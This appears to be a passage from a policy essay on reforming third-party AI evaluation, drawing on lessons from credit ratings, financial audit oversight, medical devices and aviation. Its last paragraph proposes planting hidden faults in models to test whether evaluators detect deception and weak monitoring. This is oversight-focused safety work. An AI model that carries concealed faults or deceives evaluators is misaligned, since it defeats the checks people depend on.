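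The cheapest reform would be for AI developers to publish a list of every outside evaluation they start, with the date, the scope and the reason if it ended early. This would suit a field with so few evaluators. Outsiders could draw their own conclusions from a missing result, as in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. The Illinois law requires developers to publish the audits they receive, but its audit clause doesn't require them to list the auditors they considered and rejected. Because banks used informal previews to shop for ratings, an evaluation would need to be listed once the evaluator first gets non-public access or discusses likely findings. Disclosure would not address errors that all evaluators share.

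Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms to prevent shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The waiting periods could make audit teams harder to staff. Chiodo says a team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. The waiting periods could also weaken an incentive to be accurate, because Kempf's study of rating analysts suggests that the hope of a job at a bank can make an analyst more accurate.

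Making AI evaluators legally liable for mistakes seems less promising than it was for Moody's. A small nonprofit could never pay the damages from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does, and the risk of smaller suits might drive it out of the field. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

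They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Clark and Hadfield describe an existing example in medical devices. Five countries accept audits by approved private organizations, and officials supervise the auditors, partly by watching them at work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, although Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell how well the program worked. They cite aviation as a warning against skimping on supervision. In 2014, one official responsible for nearly 400 people who did certification work for the American aviation regulator reviewed the work of only nine.

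An overseer of AI evaluators could train a hidden fault into a model and give the model to several evaluators without telling them what the fault was. No regulator could easily have run such a test on mortgage ratings. An evaluator that missed the fault would learn of its error in weeks, and so could everyone else. The tests would be imperfect, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. But if they covered deception and weak monitoring, they would provide the quarterly checks in the example above for the claims that outsiders can't otherwise verify.
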